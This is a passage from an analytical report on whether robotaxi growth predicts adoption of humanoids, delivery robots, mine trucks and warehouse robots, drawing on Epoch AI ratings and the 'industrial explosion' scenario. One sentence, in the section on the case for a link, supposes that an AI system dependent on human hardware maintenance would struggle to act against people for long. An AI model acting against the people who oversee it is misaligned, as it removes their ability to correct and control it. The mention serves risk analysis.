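Some uses look like ordinary work. Galbot, which shipped about 800 robots in the quarter, has moved its project with the delivery company Meituan from pilot to daily operation in pharmacies, and AgiBot's robots load and assemble parts at electronics and car-parts suppliers. UBTech has raised its 2026 forecast for Walker S, its factory model, to 5,000. It would need a very large fourth quarter to reach that number, because it had shipped only about 4,100 robots of all kinds by the end of September, many of them receptionists and guides. Delivering 5,000 would be the strongest evidence so far that factories want humanoids, but showing that the factories kept using them would take data on hours worked per robot.

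### Figures that track use

For each kind of robot, some figure reflects real use more closely than the headline number, but for warehouse carriers only the operators can supply it.

| Kind of robot | Usual headline | Figure closer to use | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse carriers | Robots sold | Share of items that robots moved or picked | No industry figure |
| Pavement delivery robots | Robots and cities | Deliveries per robot per day, or revenue per robot per day | About $15 at Serve, from all sources |
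| Delivery vans | Vans and cities | Orders per van per day, or distance per van per day | About 29 km at Neolix |
| Humanoids | Robots shipped | Hours of unaided work per robot; until then, the share going to factories and warehouses | 17.7% in January–June 2026 |

All four counts should be paired with a measure of how much human help the robots needed, such as loading time per van, remote interventions per delivery, or the hours a person spent steering a humanoid.

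Rental contracts may provide better evidence sooner. The federation reports that American customers already get professional service robots mainly by renting them. Customers who pay by the month have a reason to return an idle robot, while a purchased robot can sit unused without anyone noticing. The share of rental customers who renew after a year would therefore be a more reliable sign of adoption than any of the shipment totals.

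## Whether robotaxi growth foretells growth in other robots

Renewals of rental contracts would track one robot market at a time. Some readers hope that Waymo's ride count can do more and give early warning for robots in general. Economists have a standard way to check a claim like that. Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, describe how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, chooses the series it uses to predict booms and slumps:

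- The series has to turn before the economy does, by a fairly steady interval. The OECD aims for an average of six to nine months.
- The lead needs an economic reason, because one series can run ahead of another by accident. New orders have an obvious reason, since a factory receives an order before it makes the goods.

Robotaxis can't yet fully pass the timing test. The OECD averages the lead over many turning points, but robots have had at most one take-off, and a single interval could be a coincidence. The dates can still rule out robotaxis as a leading indicator for some machines.

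### Order of arrival

In *Don't Worry, Waymo, You Can Still Catch Up*, a guest post for the newsletter Changing Lanes, Pethe argues that robotaxis are latecomers, because driverless machines were already working in mines, on farms and around airport fences.

| Machine | Start of commercial use | Scale since |
|---|---|---|
| Mine haul trucks | 2008 | 5,684 worldwide in July 2026 |
| Warehouse robots at Amazon | 2012 | 1 million by June 2025 |
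| Site patrols | no firm date | over 250,000 missions by one company by 2025 |
| Waymo's driverless rides for the public | 2020 | about 4,000 cars in November 2026 |
| Driverless tillage by John Deere tractors | 2025 | small fleets |

Pethe is right about mines. Komatsu (2026) dates its first commercial system to 2008, and Caterpillar followed in 2013. Warehouses also came first. Amazon began in 2012 with robots that moved shelves, and robots now help with 75 percent of its orders. But *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, reports that most of Amazon's machines have limited autonomy.

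His evidence on patrols is thinner. He says in one place that robots have guarded airports for "a few years" and in another that they have done so for "the better part of a decade." The only total he gives comes from one company, Asylon, which uses drones and four-legged robots.

Driverless farm equipment has not grown as robotaxis have. John Deere first showed a driverless tractor publicly in January 2022 and a revamped system in January 2025, according to DTN's *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (2025). It offered its driverless tillage equipment for sale from autumn 2025 (John Deere, 2025), when Waymo already had more than 2,000 cars. In May 2026, U.S. Sugar put five driverless tractors to work in Florida and called this the largest commercial use in the American sugar industry, according to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026). An executive at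 Hexagon, which makes positioning equipment for tractors, expects mostly autonomous machinery to reach dealerships in five to ten years, according to FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*.

A type of robot can also enter the market long before its numbers grow quickly. Autonomous mine trucks had been in commercial use for 16 years when their numbers jumped. The table's counts come from Mining Technology, except the latest, which comes from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

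| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

In 2026, the fleet of autonomous mining trucks passed the nearly 5,000 that Mining Technology had expected for the end of 2030, though the latest total includes trucks that are equipped for autonomy but may still have a driver. China accounted for 91 percent of the trucks added in two years, while growth elsewhere slowed from 15 percent to 6 percent. Waymo's rides are unlikely to have caused the Chinese boom, although the two grew at about the same time.

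Robotaxi ride counts therefore cannot predict the spread of warehouse carriers, which had already happened, and they were not a useful early sign of the rise in mine trucks. They could still predict growth in robots that are not yet widespread, especially those that handle objects in factories and homes, but only if those robots and robotaxis grow for the same reason.

Pethe's explanation of why some autonomous machines arrived before others gives a reason to doubt that robotaxi growth foretells growth in other robots. He thinks adoption depends on where a machine works, who is liable when it fails, whether it makes financial sense, and how much experience its operator has. Mines, for example, have private, fenced roads, owners who already answer for safety on the site, and high costs for drivers in remote places. Robotaxis face the hardest version of every condition. If he is right, each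 market will grow quickly once its own conditions are met, and more robotaxi rides in Phoenix won't settle who is liable when an autonomous tractor fails.

He also sees a common set of AI methods emerging across cars, tractors and humanoids, which would let developers in each field learn from the others. But he expects developers still catching up to learn from the fields that solved autonomy first, so robotaxi developers would mostly be the ones learning.

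### What other robots share with a robotaxi

The clearest overlap between robotaxis and other robots is in their parts. Every commercial robotaxi service uses electric cars, whose batteries give sensors and chips a steady supply of power, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles*. Vans, carriers and humanoids also need sensors, chips and batteries, so cheaper ones help all of them. But robotaxis probably contribute little to the fall in price, because the world's robotaxi fleet is tiny compared with the millions of electric cars that ordinary drivers buy each year, many with driver-assistance systems that use similar parts. The price of sensors is therefore a better indicator of this effect than the number of rides.

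Software developed for robotaxis should carry over to other vehicles, such as trucks and delivery vans. Remote assistance carries over too, since a stuck van needs the same sort of advice as a stuck taxi. Regulators can also apply their experience with robotaxis to other vehicles. After years of supervising robotaxis, California announced rules in April 2026 that opened the way for driverless trucks and transit. Experience can also lead regulators to restrict driverless vehicles, as China did when it froze permits after the Wuhan outage.

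The overlap shrinks once a robot has to pick something up. Rivière and Denain give several reasons why moving around is more forgiving than handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. It also has no contact forces to manage when it is only moving around, and movement skills learned in simulation carry over to reality better than handling skills do. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) describes transfer between tasks as happening at several levels, from language at the top to motor skills at the bottom. A car and a kitchen robot could share the upper levels, such as recognising a child or following an instruction, but they have little in common at the bottom, because learning to steer doesn't prepare a robot to grip objects.

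Homes are also difficult for robots because they keep changing. A factory can arrange its floor around a robot, but owners are unlikely to want to retrain a home robot whenever they buy new pots.

Companies that buy robots also differ from robotaxi riders, because they often have to rebuild their workplaces around the robots. Staples Canada removed the conveyors from its largest fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half of its online orders, to make room for robots. Growth in robotaxi rides doesn't predict how many companies will make such changes.

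### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain rated how well the best available robot performed each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape. They excluded scripted and remotely operated robots, and therefore most industrial robots in use.

| Stage, February 2026 | Moving around | Handling objects at work | Household jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In commercial production | Underwater inspection | Picking varied items in a warehouse | |
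| Pilot use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building | | |
| Works in the laboratory | | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals |

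All three movement tasks had reached real-world use, compared with one of the other eleven. Robotaxis are not among the 14 tasks, though the review mentions them as the best-known case of navigation. Including them would widen the gap.

Warehouse picking is the exception because a company can design the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists interviewed for the review estimated that robots in such warehouses are more than 99 percent reliable.

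Laundry folding shows how much the variety of objects matters. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 percent passed inspection. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining, and they advise readers not to assume it unless somebody has shown it. The same caution applies to drawing conclusions about robot arms from robotaxis.

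Some ratings may already be too low after ten months, because the field moves quickly. The designer of a set of test tasks for humanoids said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Robots without force sensing had used a key in a lock and spread peanut butter. However, Physical Intelligence's average success rate on those tasks was about 52 percent, and a robot that fails half the time is hard to sell. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that robots failed roughly 88 percent of household tasks.

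### The gap in training compute

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has driven much of AI's progress in other fields. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 manipulation models tested on real robots, and fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the largest of their time. In August 2025, that trend was at about 1 percent of the trend for the largest AI models of any kind.

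The 1 percent figure overstates the compute used for robot training because many manipulation models start from a language or image model, and Epoch AI included the compute used to train that model. The largest amount it found for robot training alone was about 10²³ operations, less than 0.1 percent of the compute used to train frontier models.

Lack of money probably doesn't explain why manipulation models are small, since several of the strongest come from companies that train far larger models. Epoch AI attributes their size to a shortage of robot data and perhaps to hardware limits. If those constraints eased, companies could quickly train larger manipulation models with the compute they already have.

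Another hundred million miles of driving data would contain next to nothing about how a towel folds or how hard to squeeze a glass. Makers of robot arms get that data from people who steer robots through a task by hand, from simulation, and from robots already handling objects at work. This weakens one supposed way that robotaxis could help other robots, the feedback loop from driving data.

Progress could also come from general-purpose AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that advances in general models currently do little to improve robots, because small models already parse commands and identify objects well enough. Above some level of ability, though, general models might control robots directly or greatly improve how other models learn to control them. In an early sign of this, Anthropic reports that newer general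 models are getting better at supervising the specialised software that moves robot arms, though on most tasks the arm still does better unsupervised. Such an advance could come suddenly, and counts of robotaxi rides would not help predict it.

### Robots that build robots

The question matters most to people who think robotics could transform the economy within years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In their scenario, AI that has become good at thinking first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, including those who make robots. After that, robots produce more robots, and output can grow without more people.

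The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling under full automation in two ways:

- **From capital.** American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that output went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1). Abundant AI labour might make the machines two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate to a year or less.
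- **From wages.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A humanoid that worked round the clock and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work, and it might cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which stretches this to between one and two years. Savings on human planning could bring it back to about one.

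Davidson and Hadshar trust the capital estimate more. They settle on about a year in the main text, but their appendix ends with "a few years", so the range is wide even on their own assumptions.

Growth would then speed up. Based on the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole, each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would then take a little over four years, compared with sixty at the recent pace of six years per doubling. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with how fast small animals reproduce.

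All of this rests on demanding conditions:

- AI controls robots as well as people control their own bodies, and it is cheap and plentiful.
- Robots can together do every job in the chain, including making the machines that make the parts.
- Costs keep falling as output grows, for factories and power supplies as well as robots.
- Energy and raw materials don't run short, and people don't choose to hold the process back.

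Paid rides measure none of these. Waymo's rides could grow a hundredfold while it took just as much work to build each Jaguar and then take it apart in a workshop to fit its sensors.

The labour needed to build each robot would be far more informative. Suppose a robot maker and its suppliers have 2 million hours of labour a year between them. At 200 hours per robot they can build 10,000 robots a year, and at 20 hours they can build 100,000 with the same staff. As the hours per robot approach zero, the workforce stops limiting production. The figure has to include suppliers' labour, because a company can cut its own hours by buying finished parts.

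Public data allow a crude estimate of another useful figure, the time a robot takes to pay for itself. In an hour-long demonstration, a humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. Working three shifts, it would do three-quarters of one person's job, or $30,000 of work a year. At a price of about $130,000, it would take more than four years to pay for itself, even if it needed no repairs or helpers. That is about ten times the five months in the wage estimate.

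Growth in the total number of robots is the slowest measure to reflect a change in adoption, but the hardest to misread. The number of industrial robots in factories grew 9 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years, so no acceleration is visible.

### The case for a link and the case against

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a group called Multiplier, offers funding for work on questions like these. It lists as unanswered how far progress in self-driving cars, military drones, industrial robots and humanoids carries over from one to another. One reason it gives for tracking robotics is that an AI system that still needs people to maintain its hardware would have trouble acting against them for long.

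The best case for a link is that better AI may eventually make every kind of robot useful, but reach the more forgiving tasks first. Driving would then take off some years before folding laundry, and a boom in rides would be an early sign of growth in other robots, even if it did not cause that growth. Epoch AI's ratings fit this picture well, since the movement tasks are ahead in almost every case. Waymo has also shown that a machine can work among strangers in an open environment for more than 200 million miles, which no robot arm has come close to matching.

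If better AI connects robotaxi growth to growth in other robots, rides are a poor measure of that connection. Waymo's software could already carry the public without a driver in 2020, when the company gave only a few hundred rides a week. Most of the growth since then came from more cars, cities and permits, and rides would have grown a good deal even if the AI had stopped improving. For the same reason, the slowdown in 2026 doesn't suggest that adoption of warehouse arms will slow. Removing the driver was the informative event, and the later growth in rides adds little evidence about other robots.

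The dates are also evidence against a general link. Carriers and mine trucks came before robotaxis, and Neolix's delivery vans, the robots most similar to robotaxis, already outnumber them. A growing robotaxi business is reasonable evidence for growth in driverless lorries, and perhaps in vans outside China, because it suggests that software, regulators and remote staff can cope on public roads. It is weak evidence for growth in robots that work with their hands, because those are held back by a shortage of data on handling objects, which robotaxis don't collect.
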